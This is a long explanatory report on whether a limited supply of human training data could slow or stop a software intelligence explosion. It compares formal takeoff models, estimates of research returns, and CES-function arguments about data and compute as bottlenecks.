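# Human data as a limit on a software-driven intelligence explosion

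## What is a software intelligence explosion, and where does human data enter it?

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research and improve the algorithms and training methods behind AI. This produces better AI researchers, which make the next improvement sooner, all on roughly the same stock of computer chips. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes the software version, in which the feedback loop is strong enough to accelerate AI progress while neither the number of human researchers nor the supply of compute (the calculation that chips can perform) grows.

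Researchers single out software because it can improve quickly. New chips take years of manufacturing and construction (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*), whereas a laboratory can use an improved model in its own research almost at once. But "software" in this literature means nearly everything apart from the hardware, including training data, much of which comes from people. A definition that holds chips and researchers constant leaves open what happens to this data, and people do not write, demonstrate or judge any faster because an algorithm has improved. So the loop of AI improving AI might need human data faster than people can supply it.

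### How the loop works

The loop starts when AI systems do AI research by proposing changes to how models learn, writing the code, running the experiments and interpreting the results. The changes that work raise algorithmic efficiency, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a laboratory can train an equally good model with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. On one simple measure, the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026.

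The laboratory can then use its chips to train a more capable model. Similar reductions in the compute needed to run models let the same chips run more copies. Either way, the next round of research has more or better labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers, and if it needs no more compute to run than today's models, a single leading developer, which now employs thousands of people, could have enough compute to sustain a workforce equal to at least millions of top human researchers.

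AI systems already do part of AI research. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's own reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, and that the share of research work they completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August of that year. Humans still direct the work, so this falls short of automated AI research, in which AI systems do all the research without humans.

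More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, illustrates this with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. Progress slows down if each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, but accelerates into an intelligence explosion if each needs only one and a half times as many.

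| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers at work | Fizzle: papers needed | Fizzle: months taken | Explosion: papers needed | Explosion: months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | about 1.1 |

In the exploding case, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. Taken literally, this implies infinitely many doublings within eight months, though physical limits would intervene first. The labour force doubles each time, so progress speeds up if each doubling is less than twice as hard as the last.

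The returns to software research, *r*, measure this balance as the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Under full automation, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, continues at a steady rate if *r* is exactly 1, and slows if *r* is below 1. In the toy example, *r* is about 0.6 for the fizzle and about 1.7 for the explosion. Chan and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, based on the history of three subfields of AI research. Those estimates would point to an explosion if *r* stayed constant and there were no other obstacles, but Chan and colleagues list a shortage of data as one possible obstacle.

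Economists put the same idea more generally. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining when AI systems are enough to keep progress accelerating without growth in any outside input, such as human labour or training compute. A tool that makes every researcher twice as productive may not meet this condition, because it can raise the speed of progress once without making it keep rising. In a rough calculation, they find that the loop would sustain itself if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models, raised research productivity by at least 15%. Reports from AI engineers imply about 9% per point since coding agents arrived, though Cunningham and colleagues warn that the data are poor and note that the figure has been rising.

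Evidence from November 2026 has not settled the matter. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic from the inside and found that it was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, according to a quotation in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a newsletter essay by an OpenAI employee. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that METR attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty, and that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. Even if accurate, the estimate is a poor test of a software explosion, because the theory is about what happens when compute stops growing, and sceptics cited by Hyperdimensional observe that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing even faster.

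### Where human data comes in

Human data enters the loop at the step where better algorithms produce more capable AI. An AI system's ability depends on its algorithms, training compute and training data, but formal models of the loop differ in whether they include data. People supply this data today in four main ways.

The largest kind of human data by volume is pretraining text, the books, web pages and code from which a model learns by predicting what comes next. For example, Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) observes that AI mastered the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, from millions of blog posts, tutorials, programming forum answers and pieces of working code, each using the idea in a slightly different setting, rather than from the paper that introduced it.

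Expert demonstrations are worked examples for a model to imitate. In a programme reportedly called Project Mercury, OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers around $150 an hour to build financial models as training data.

Human judgements set the standard for a good answer. For example, physicians wrote the scoring rubrics for HealthBench, which tests how well AI systems respond to health questions. Once a rubric exists, a language model can often do the marking. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, describes AI companies using language models at massive scale for grading and filtering that once needed a person.

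Human data also enters through reinforcement-learning (RL) environments, which are simulated tasks with a built-in score, on which a model improves by trial and reward. The start-up Mechanize builds them from real software, and the AI has to reproduce a complex program that human experts wrote. The experts' program sets the target, so the task depends on human work even though nobody demonstrates how to do it. Similar environments exist outside programming. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a specialist in cross-border leveraged buyouts (company purchases financed largely by debt) who designs a mock workplace for an AI agent, with a data room, spreadsheets and criteria for success.

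The same amount of human work supports much more training in some of these forms than in others. A demonstration shows one way of doing one task, while an environment lets a model practise as often as the available chips allow, but only on the task that someone thought to build.

### What "fixed" human data could mean

To say that human data stays fixed during an explosion can mean three things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

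The most literal reading is a fixed token count. Tokens are the fragments of words into which models divide text, and a fixed count means the training set never gets longer, whether people or AI write the text. The laboratory can only replace bad tokens with good ones. This limit has less to do with people than it seems, because training on each token takes compute. As Forethought notes, a laboratory whose training compute stays fixed cannot keep multiplying its data by ten, even with an endless supply.

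Another reading, which the AI researcher David Rein has given to clarify the assumption, fixes the stock of human data when the explosion begins. AI systems can collect no new data from the world, but they can generate unlimited synthetic data to train on. AlphaZero, which mastered chess in about four hours by playing against itself, is the standard example of how far this approach can take a system. However, chess has exact rules and a clear winner, and it is unclear whether the method carries over to AI research.

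The last reading is that people go on writing and companies go on hiring experts, but human data grows more slowly than everything else in the loop. Chan and colleagues point to a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. Under full automation, by contrast, efficiency gains at their current pace would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years.

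A lab that hires another hundred bankers to produce data halfway through the explosion violates the assumption of no new collection, though its human data may still be growing slowly. Adding AI-written proofs to its training runs violates only the assumption of a fixed token count. The argument over an explosion depends on the other two assumptions, no new collection and slow growth, because only those limit what people contribute.

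### Three kinds of shortage and three times it could bite

A token count also doesn't show what kind of data a laboratory lacks. Forethought uses the researcher Herbie Bradley's division into quantity, quality and coverage. Quantity means more of what the laboratory already has, such as more encyclopaedia articles or more coding tasks of the same difficulty. Quality means data that teaches the same skills through better examples, such as expert-checked, step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems, harder coding tasks, or the old data with the worst of it removed. Coverage means knowledge and skills missing from the existing data, such as how to operate the machines in a factory.

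These categories overlap. Forethought's other example of coverage is a recording of an expert building a financial model step by step, when earlier data included only finished models. Project Mercury's bankers may well have supplied this kind of data as well as improving quality. The division is still useful because the remedies differ. Filtering can improve the quality of a dataset, but it cannot add a skill that nobody has recorded.

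A shortage of human data could matter at three times. The first is before AI research is automated, while progress continues much as it does now, through larger training runs and human researchers with AI assistance. Forethought thinks that limits on the quantity and quality of data are already reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs. The data may also cover some skills poorly. Code is abundant, but few records show research taste, the sense of which experiments are worth running. If skills learned in RL environments transfer poorly from one task to another, companies may have to create data for most of the kinds of work involved in AI research.

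By Forethought's definition, the explosion begins at about the point where an AI company would make as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers, working without recent AI. From then on, the stock of human data may lose value in both quality and coverage. Experts' work stops being the best example to copy once AI does better work, and no person has written about the techniques that AI has just invented.

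After the explosion, or during its later stages, AI spreads to other work. Toner and colleagues raise the possibility that training an AI to do a particular job well will require a great deal of "last-mile" data about that job. AI companies are well placed to record their own research but not what happens in other industries, so they could conceivably automate AI research fully and still lack the data to use the resulting AI elsewhere.

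These periods would overlap in practice. The main subject here is the explosion itself, because a shortage of human data during it could break the loop. A shortage beforehand would delay the start, and one afterwards would limit how far the results reach.

Forethought expects data shortages to slow the explosion but not to stop it from accelerating, and would be surprised if they more than doubled its length. The AI news site Transformer, in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, reports the contrary view of Tom Reed, a former researcher at the governance institute GovAI. Reed argues that much of the data needed to master AI research does not exist yet, and that producing it would prolong the process by several years. The two sides disagree about whether an AI could learn general skills from mostly synthetic data and a small number of real examples, or would need large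 amounts of real-world data.

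## How do models of AI takeoff count data?

Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion come from small mathematical models of how the results of AI research feed back into further research. Most of these models divide AI progress into compute and software, and count data as part of software instead of giving it its own variable. This treats better data as a product of research, like a better algorithm, rather than a supply that research could run short of. Cunningham and colleagues do include data as a separate input to AI capabilities, but they have almost no figures for it. The forecasts therefore offer little direct evidence on whether a shortage of human data would break the feedback loop.

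### The equation the models share

The models descend from a theory of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it reads:

Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, L is research labour, and Ȧ is the rate at which research raises efficiency. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, doubling their number less than doubles the speed of progress, because they duplicate work or wait for one another. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become to find as efficiency rises. Economists call this kind of model semi-endogenous because research inside the model produces the growth, but growth continues at a steady rate only if the number of researchers, which is set outside the model, keeps rising.

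Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

Ȧ / A = L^λ × A^(−β)

More labour raises the growth rate, and higher efficiency lowers it. To keep growth steady while efficiency doubles, research labour has to double β/λ times. Put the other way round, each doubling of research labour supports λ/β doublings of efficiency. That ratio is *r*, the returns to software research:

r = λ / β

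The earlier definition of *r* counted doublings of cumulative research effort, which comes to the same thing when labour grows at a steady rate.

Full automation changes where the labour comes from. On a fixed stock of chips, a laboratory that doubles its efficiency can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. Replacing L with A, the growth rate becomes proportional to:

A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

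This grows with A only if λ is larger than β, that is, if *r* is above 1. In Forethought's toy example, λ is 1, and β is about 1.6 in the fizzle and about 0.6 in the explosion.

The equation has no term for data. Any effect it has must be included in A, as part of what makes AI systems more efficient, or in the exponents that researchers estimate from past progress.

### Data as part of software

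Tom Davidson, a researcher now at Forethought, built one of the early formal models of AI takeoff in a 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. His compute-centric framework includes software research, hardware research and growing spending on chips, and AI gradually takes over research tasks. Capability depends on effective compute, which is the physical compute used in training multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and there is no separate variable for data.

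In Forethought's 2025 report on automated AI research, Daniel Eth and Davidson focus on software progress. They count growth in the quantity of data as part of growth in compute, because developers increase the two together. They count better data, and better techniques for obtaining it, as software progress. When they hold hardware fixed to study an explosion, they therefore exclude growth in the quantity of data, while its quality keeps improving through research.

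Eth and Davidson then examine two obstacles. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments automated researchers can run, and training each new model may take months. Their answer to both is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, and a laboratory can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If efficiency improves thirtyfold, for example, it can train a model with ten times the effective compute in a third of the time. Human data might also go further if better algorithms learned more from each example, but Eth and Davidson do not treat data as an obstacle. They mention AI-generated training data only as one of the ways AI already helps research.

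Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, turn the equation into a simulation. Their starting point is AI that can replace every human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Research then has two inputs, AI labour and compute for experiments. Labour grows with software and compute stays constant. They combine the two in a form that lets extra labour partly make up for missing compute, so a shortage of chips slows research without ever halting it. The cost shows up as an extra exponent, α (alpha), which measures how much of research progress depends on labour:

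r = λα / β

Their middle values are 0.6 for λ, 0.5 for α and 0.25 for β, which gives an *r* of 1.2. If labour were the only input, the same λ and β would give 2.4, so including experimental compute that stops growing halves *r*. The model has no exponent for human data.

In their simulation, Davidson and Houlden assume that full automation at first speeds up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. They place the limits of software 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the starting point, and assume that *r* falls steadily to zero as software approaches those limits. If *r* starts at their median of 1.2, it drops below 1 after about a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the limits, and progress then begins to slow. Across many runs, they find about a 60% chance that the explosion compresses more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into one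 year, and about a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten.

The estimate of *r* shows most clearly how compute and data are counted. It starts at 1.4, the figure that the research group Epoch AI found for image-recognition programs. It doubles to 2.8 because better training also produces smarter AI, and rises to 4 to include techniques applied after the main training run. It then falls to 3 because compute for experiments will stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers will no longer have ever-larger hardware on which to find easy gains. A last cut, to 1.2, allows for returns worsening over time. Two of the three cuts correct for the growing compute that past researchers had, but none corrects for their growing data.

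Davidson and Houlden do count data when they estimate how far software can improve, and there it favors an explosion. They list ways AI could improve on a human's lifetime of learning. On one reading of how language models scale, the brain learns from far too little data for its size, and correcting this could be worth a factor of 10 to 100,000. An AI could also gain a factor of 3 to 10 by spending all its time on relevant material, and a factor of 3 to perhaps 300 by learning from better material. They expect AI systems to curate such data themselves and to include demonstrations of superhuman performance.

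Multiplied together, these three factors make up about two of the four orders of magnitude in Davidson and Houlden's low estimate of the room for improvement above human learning. In their high estimate, the factors make up eight or nine of fourteen, though Davidson and Houlden cut that total to ten because it seemed too large. So roughly half of the room they see above human learning consists of more or better data. An intelligence explosion could use that room only if AI systems could produce the data, and the simulation assumes they can.

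Davidson and Houlden acknowledge part of the problem. They do not model how AI would improve software, for instance by generating synthetic data or designing new algorithms. They also warn that it may be aggressive to assume capabilities will keep rising with compute as they have, because a laboratory may have to start using significant compute to make high-quality data. In their accounts, a data shortage would therefore appear as a need for more compute. That is reasonable for synthetic data, which chips produce, but it does not account for data that only people or the outside world can supply.

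According to Davidson and Houlden, the takeoff forecast behind AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, relies less on *r* and more on estimates of how long human researchers would need to build superhuman AI without AI assistance. The forecasters then estimate how much AI would speed up that work. Their figures are fivefold for an AI that codes better than any human and 417-fold for one that outdoes the best human researchers. Their median estimate for the time from superhuman coder to superintelligent researcher is eight months. Davidson and Houlden's own model gives about a 20% chance of something faster.

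This method can count a wait for data only as part of the human researchers' time, so the speed-up shortens the wait along with everything else. That would be right for cleaning a dataset, but wrong for data that arrives no sooner when research speeds up, such as the results of a year-long project at a bank.

### Data as an input of its own

Cunningham and colleagues draw the loop as a graph. Each point is a quantity, and an arrow from one point to another means the first helps produce the second. The strength of each arrow is its elasticity, the percentage change in the second quantity when the first rises by 1%.

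The smallest version of the graph is Jones's model, which has no AI. Research labour and existing efficiency produce new algorithmic improvements, which add to efficiency and so form a single feedback loop. Without more labour, the growth rate of efficiency rises only if this self-feedback elasticity exceeds 1, meaning that a 1% rise in efficiency raises the speed of improvement by more than 1%. In the notation above, the elasticity is 1−β, so it exceeds 1 only if improvements become easier to find over time. Cunningham and colleagues report that the elasticity is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors.

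The next version adds AI capabilities. Algorithmic efficiency and training compute together produce capabilities, and capabilities, alongside human researchers, produce new algorithms. This is the core feedback loop. To find its strength, one follows a 1% rise in efficiency around the graph. It raises capabilities by some percentage, which in turn raises the speed of improvement by some percentage, and the overall effect is the product of the two elasticities. Progress sustains its own acceleration if:

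self-feedback elasticity + (effect of efficiency on capabilities × effect of capabilities on research) > 1

This agrees with the condition on *r*. If AI does all the research and its labour rises in proportion to efficiency, the core loop has a strength of λ and the self-feedback elasticity is 1−β, so their sum exceeds 1 exactly when λ is larger than β. Davidson and Houlden's middle values give 0.75 for the self-feedback and 0.3 for the core loop. The total is 1.05, only slightly above the threshold. If either arrow in the core loop weakened by more than a sixth, the sum would fall below 1 and their median case would be a fizzle instead of an explosion.

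The third version, which Cunningham and colleagues built to show where the loop might get stuck, adds data. Experimental compute and the compute that runs AI researchers feed into the search for new algorithms. This research improves algorithmic efficiency, which combines with training compute and data (D) to produce capabilities, and capabilities feed back into research.

The added inputs create no new loops, so the condition for acceleration looks the same as before, but the elasticities can change. If AI capabilities and another input are complements, a shortage of that input reduces what further gains in capability can do. Cunningham and colleagues discuss all these shortages as reasons why the effect of capabilities on research might weaken. In their own graph, though, data acts one step earlier, on the link from algorithms to capabilities. If a laboratory were short of data, better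 algorithms would no longer produce much more capable models, however good those models were at research. A study of how much AI helps researchers could therefore miss a data shortage, because it measures only the later link from capabilities to research.

Papers that model AI takeoff cite evidence both for and against data as a limit. Several argue that a lack of high-quality data could hold capabilities back. But Epoch AI researchers argued in 2024 that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning that a better algorithm has the same effect as a larger dataset. If so, better algorithms could make up for data that stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues, in their list of arguments against acceleration, suggest that the limit may differ by type of data. Filtering pretraining text looks like a one-time gain, while laboratories might be able to expand the data they use after pretraining,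 partly by having AI design new RL environments.

Elasticities can also fall because AI helps with only part of the work. If training depends on two algorithms and AI can improve only one, its gains speed up overall progress until the other algorithm accounts for nearly all the remaining cost. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. A low ceiling on improvement has the same effect. Code that runs at 50% of its possible efficiency can only double in efficiency. Passing the threshold once therefore does not guarantee an explosion, because the loop may weaken after a few rounds.

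Two of the economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, later summarised the position in a note for METR. They list data, along with several kinds of compute, among the shortages that could make an acceleration fizzle out, but they don't find the evidence for any of them "overwhelming". They conclude that nobody can rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are most uncertain about the link from capabilities to research.

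### How strong the loop is now

To estimate the loop's current strength, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers. The first is the return to research, which is growth in algorithmic efficiency relative to growth in research effort (both people and compute). Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, which gives a return of 1. The second is how much capability rises with efficiency. Each doubling of training compute goes with a gain of about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and they assume that doubling efficiency has the same effect. The third, which they cannot observe, is how much each point raises research effort.

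The threshold follows from the other two. With a return of 1, each doubling of efficiency requires a doubling of research effort, so the 4.5 points that come with each doubling of efficiency must also double research effort. That is about 15% a point. They compare this with an actual gain of about 9%, which they get by spreading the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released alongside Anthropic's first coding agent in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8.

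They call the fourfold gain "very likely" an overestimate. Workers tend to misjudge how much AI helps them, and engineering is only part of research. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) had already found that an earlier survey of this type gave little evidence about risk. It cited the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and earlier METR research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers.

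Other inputs from the same paper change the result substantially in either direction. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, that is only 2% to 4% a point, so the loop would have to be roughly 3.5 to 7 times stronger to sustain itself. But Anson Ho of Epoch AI has estimated that algorithmic efficiency, counting all stages of training, grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, the return to research would be about 2, the threshold would fall to around 7% a point, and the 9% would exceed it. Whether the loop sustains itself therefore depends on which published estimate one trusts, and Cunningham and colleagues say they are highly uncertain about many of these numbers.

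The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical, calculating that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. That is a much larger gap than the one between 9% and 15%, but it overlaps with what METR's survey implies. Naam points to OpenAI's records of real research tasks, where its models worked without human help only 86% of the time on jobs that would take a person less than 15 minutes. They reached 80% reliability only on tasks of about 15 minutes, while a leading model did so on three-hour tasks in METR's coding benchmark. Naam notes that the tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that benchmark scores overstate how much research AI can do alone.

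Experiments on a single research problem give him some support. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress almost stopped once spending reached a few thousand dollars per run, apparently because they had used up the easy ideas. Spending on human researchers kept producing gains for longer.

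Evidence of faster AI progress does not settle the question either, because an explosion requires each gain to produce a larger one. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, for instance, measures speed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) expresses the condition for an explosion as a number that works like the reproduction number of a disease. The number is the boost that better AI gives to research, multiplied by the share of this boost that survives testing, training and deployment, and divided by the rate at which further progress becomes harder. Gains grow from one generation of models to the next if the number is above 1 and die away if it is below 1.

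In Burtsev's basic model, adding compute or staff speeds up progress without changing this number. Progress can therefore be fast in a loop that is too weak to sustain itself, and a loop that has just become strong enough may still look like ordinary growth. To tell them apart, researchers would need to measure the boost and the rising difficulty over several generations of models.

Burtsev's core model has no variable for data either, but it suggests that a shortage could also slow an explosion by lengthening the time between models. However much research a laboratory does, its gains can build on each other only as fast as improvements return in the next model. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, a gain would take at least about ten months to double. If each new model had to wait for people to produce fresh data, doubling would take longer even if the reproduction number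 stayed above 1.

### When revenue pays for data

All the estimates so far hold compute and data fixed. In their largest model, Cunningham and colleagues let both grow with economic output. More capable AI raises output, which pays for more chips and data, and these raise capabilities again. Output can mean the GDP of a country or the revenue of one AI company. For AI companies, this loop already exists, since those that earn more from better models can hire more experts to write training data. Economic activity also creates data as a by-product when people and firms use AI.

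The condition now adds the strength of several loops, and the total has to exceed 1. For a company that could buy data but no more chips, it reduces to two terms:

core loop ÷ (1 − self-feedback elasticity) + (effect of capabilities on revenue × effect of data on capabilities) > 1

With the 9% estimate, the first term is about 0.6, so the data loop would have to contribute about 0.4 to start a self-sustaining acceleration. It could do so if, for example, a 1% rise in capabilities brought in 1% more revenue and a 1% rise in data produced 0.4% more capability. Nobody knows whether these figures are realistic. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what laboratories spend on data, and they ask companies to publish their spending.

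This extension also assumes that new data grows in proportion to output, so that 1% more revenue buys 1% more new data. That is plausible for a company hiring a few hundred more bankers or programmers, but less so for one hiring the leading experts in a small field, because they are few and higher pay cannot quickly train more. Cunningham and colleagues say that a growing company can afford more chips and data as long as its purchases do not push up their prices much. They also expect the larger economic loops to run more slowly than the loop inside the laboratory, and leave those larger loops out of their main estimate.

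Paying for data therefore relaxes the limit but doesn't remove it. In the extension, "fixed" human data still grows, at the same rate as the company's budget. The other models either don't address how human data grows or assume that AI can make the data it needs.

| Model | Inputs | Place of data | If data stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 framework | Software research, hardware research, spending on chips | No variable of its own | No change |
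| Forethought, 2025 (Eth and Davidson) | Research effort, with chips fixed | Quantity counted with compute, quality with software | No change, unless researchers lower *r* by hand |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI labour, with experimental compute fixed | Part of software, and about half of the room for improvement above human learning | No direct change; making data would use up fixed compute |
| AI 2027 takeoff forecast | Time human researchers would need, and the speed-up from AI | No variable of its own | Longer human research time, which the speed-up then shortens |
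| Burtsev | Boost from AI, share of it that survives, rising difficulty, delay | No variable of its own | No direct change; waiting for data would lengthen the delay |
| Cunningham and colleagues, core loop | Human labour, AI capabilities, training compute | Absent | No change |
| Cunningham and colleagues, with bottlenecks | The same, plus experimental compute, compute to run AI researchers, and data | Input to capabilities | Better algorithms may add less capability, which weakens the loop |
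| Cunningham and colleagues, with economic loops | The same, plus economic output | Input to capabilities that output pays for | The data loop disappears and the remaining loops have to exceed 1 without it |

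## What does an input that stops growing do to the feedback loop?

In Cunningham and colleagues' graph, a shortage of human data weakens the link from better algorithms to more capable AI. How much depends on whether better algorithms can make up for the missing data. If they can, the feedback loop may continue almost as before. If they can't, capability approaches a ceiling, and its growth stops accelerating well below that ceiling.

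### Substitutes and complements in one formula

Economists often describe how inputs replace each other with a CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution. Let x be effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) and D the stock of human data. With equal weights on the two, capability C is:

C = (½ x^ρ + ½ D^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ (rho) controls how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is 1, the formula is a plain average, and a unit of effective compute always makes up for a missing unit of data. If ρ is very negative, C is close to the smaller of the two inputs, and more compute adds almost nothing without more data. Many papers instead use the elasticity of substitution σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1−ρ). Inputs are substitutes if ρ is above 0 (σ above 1) and complements if ρ is below 0 (σ below 1).

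Now fix D at 1 and start x at 1, so that capability also starts at 1. Since the stock of chips doesn't grow, x can rise only through better algorithms. The elasticity of capability to x, written ε, is:

ε = x^ρ / (x^ρ + 1)

ε starts at one half for any value of ρ, so a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by about 0.5%. After that, how ε changes depends on the sign of ρ.

If ρ is 0, x^ρ is always 1 and ε stays at one half. The CES formula is undefined at exactly 0, but it approaches the square root of xD as ρ approaches 0. Capability then grows more slowly than efficiency, but it grows by the same proportion each time efficiency doubles and has no upper limit. If ρ is above 0, x^ρ grows and ε rises towards 1, so fixed human data matters less and less. If ρ is below 0, x^ρ shrinks and ε falls towards 0. In that case, better algorithms cannot raise capability above 2^(−1/ρ) times its starting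 level while D stays at 1.

### Where the acceleration ends

An example with invented numbers shows what a falling ε does to the loop. Suppose the self-feedback elasticity is 0.3 and a 1% rise in capability raises the speed of improvement by 2%. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is then:

0.3 + 2ε > 1

This holds as long as ε is above 0.35. At the start ε is 0.5, the total is 1.3, and progress accelerates. If ρ is 0 or higher, progress keeps accelerating. If ρ is negative, ε eventually falls to 0.35, when x^ρ reaches 0.35/0.65, or about 0.54.

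| ρ | Ceiling on capability (start = 1) | Efficiency when acceleration ends (start = 1) | Capability at that point | Fastest growth rate of efficiency (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | never ends | – | no limit |
| −0.1 | 1,024 | about 490 | 13.8 | 2.5 |
| −0.2 | 32 | about 22 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| −0.4 | 5.7 | about 4.7 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| −1 | 2 | about 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

With ρ at −1, growth stops accelerating before efficiency has doubled, and never exceeds its starting rate by more than about 10%. With ρ at −0.2, growth keeps accelerating through more than four doublings of efficiency. Small differences in ρ therefore lead to very different forecasts, but in both cases the acceleration ends long before capability gets near its ceiling.

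Efficiency keeps rising after its growth stops accelerating. With ρ at −0.2, the growth rate peaks once efficiency has risen 22-fold, and it doesn't fall back to its starting level until efficiency has risen about 600-fold. With ρ at −1, it returns to that level after a gain of less than fourfold. The loop could therefore still change AI a great deal after it stops accelerating, though without the runaway growth that an intelligence explosion implies.

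Capability can also stop accelerating sooner than efficiency does, because successive gains in efficiency add less and less capability. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by adding a term for how fast ε is changing. In the example with ρ at −0.2, capability growth peaks after only a sixfold gain in efficiency. With ρ at −1, capability growth slows from the start, even though efficiency accelerates for a while. An outside observer tracking only algorithmic efficiency could therefore mistake a loop already short of data for an explosion.

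The result also depends on the loop's starting total, which is 1.3 in the example but only 1.05 with Davidson and Houlden's middle values. With those values, a ρ of −0.2 would end the acceleration after about a fivefold gain instead of a 22-fold one.

The equal weights are also an assumption. If data had a weight of more than 0.65 instead of 0.5, ε would start below 0.35 and the loop would not accelerate even at the beginning, whatever the value of ρ. Fixed data could therefore prevent an explosion even without a negative ρ.

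### The parallel dispute over compute

Researchers have already had this argument about another input, the compute that laboratories use for experiments. In that debate, the CES function combines research labour and compute to produce the speed of software progress. A negative ρ therefore limits how fast AI can improve, whereas in the example above it limits how capable AI can become.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reconstructs the sceptics' case. Epoch AI had pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. If AI research worked the same way, no number of AI researchers could make software progress more than about six times faster than today. Economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap the speed at between 2 and 100 times today's.

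Forethought thinks the true value of ρ for AI research probably lies between −0.2 and 0. At −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 32 times. Forecasts across this range differ little for increases in research labour of up to about a thousandfold, and differ clearly only at about 100,000-fold. On this view, compute is unlikely to block an explosion in its early stages but could well do so later. Forethought puts the chance of an explosion despite the compute limit at 10–40%, defining an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute in under a year without more hardware.

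Several of its reasons concern the economists' evidence. The manufacturing estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. And studies over longer periods find values of ρ closer to 0. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms need time to invent production methods that suit a new mix of inputs, and Forethought adds that fast-thinking AI might do so in days or weeks.

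Forethought's other main reason is that it considers a maximum speed below ten times today's pace implausible, because abundant researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better and stop failing ones early. It concedes that a sceptic could accept a low maximum, so much of the dispute depends on untested intuitions.

Not all of these reasons carry over to human data. Forethought mentions a thought experiment in which enough AI researchers work through a neural network's calculations in their heads, so that labour could in principle replace compute entirely, however impractical that would be. There is no equivalent for a skill or fact that nobody has recorded, because reasoning alone may not recover it. The argument about reorganising research carries over. If there are several ways to build better AI, laboratories will favour the ones that need the least human data, so the relevant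 ρ is that of the best available method rather than today's.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research directly. They used data on staff, wages and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that time. If the companies responded by using far more compute per researcher, compute can presumably substitute for people. They estimated σ at 2.58, which would make compute and researchers strong substitutes.

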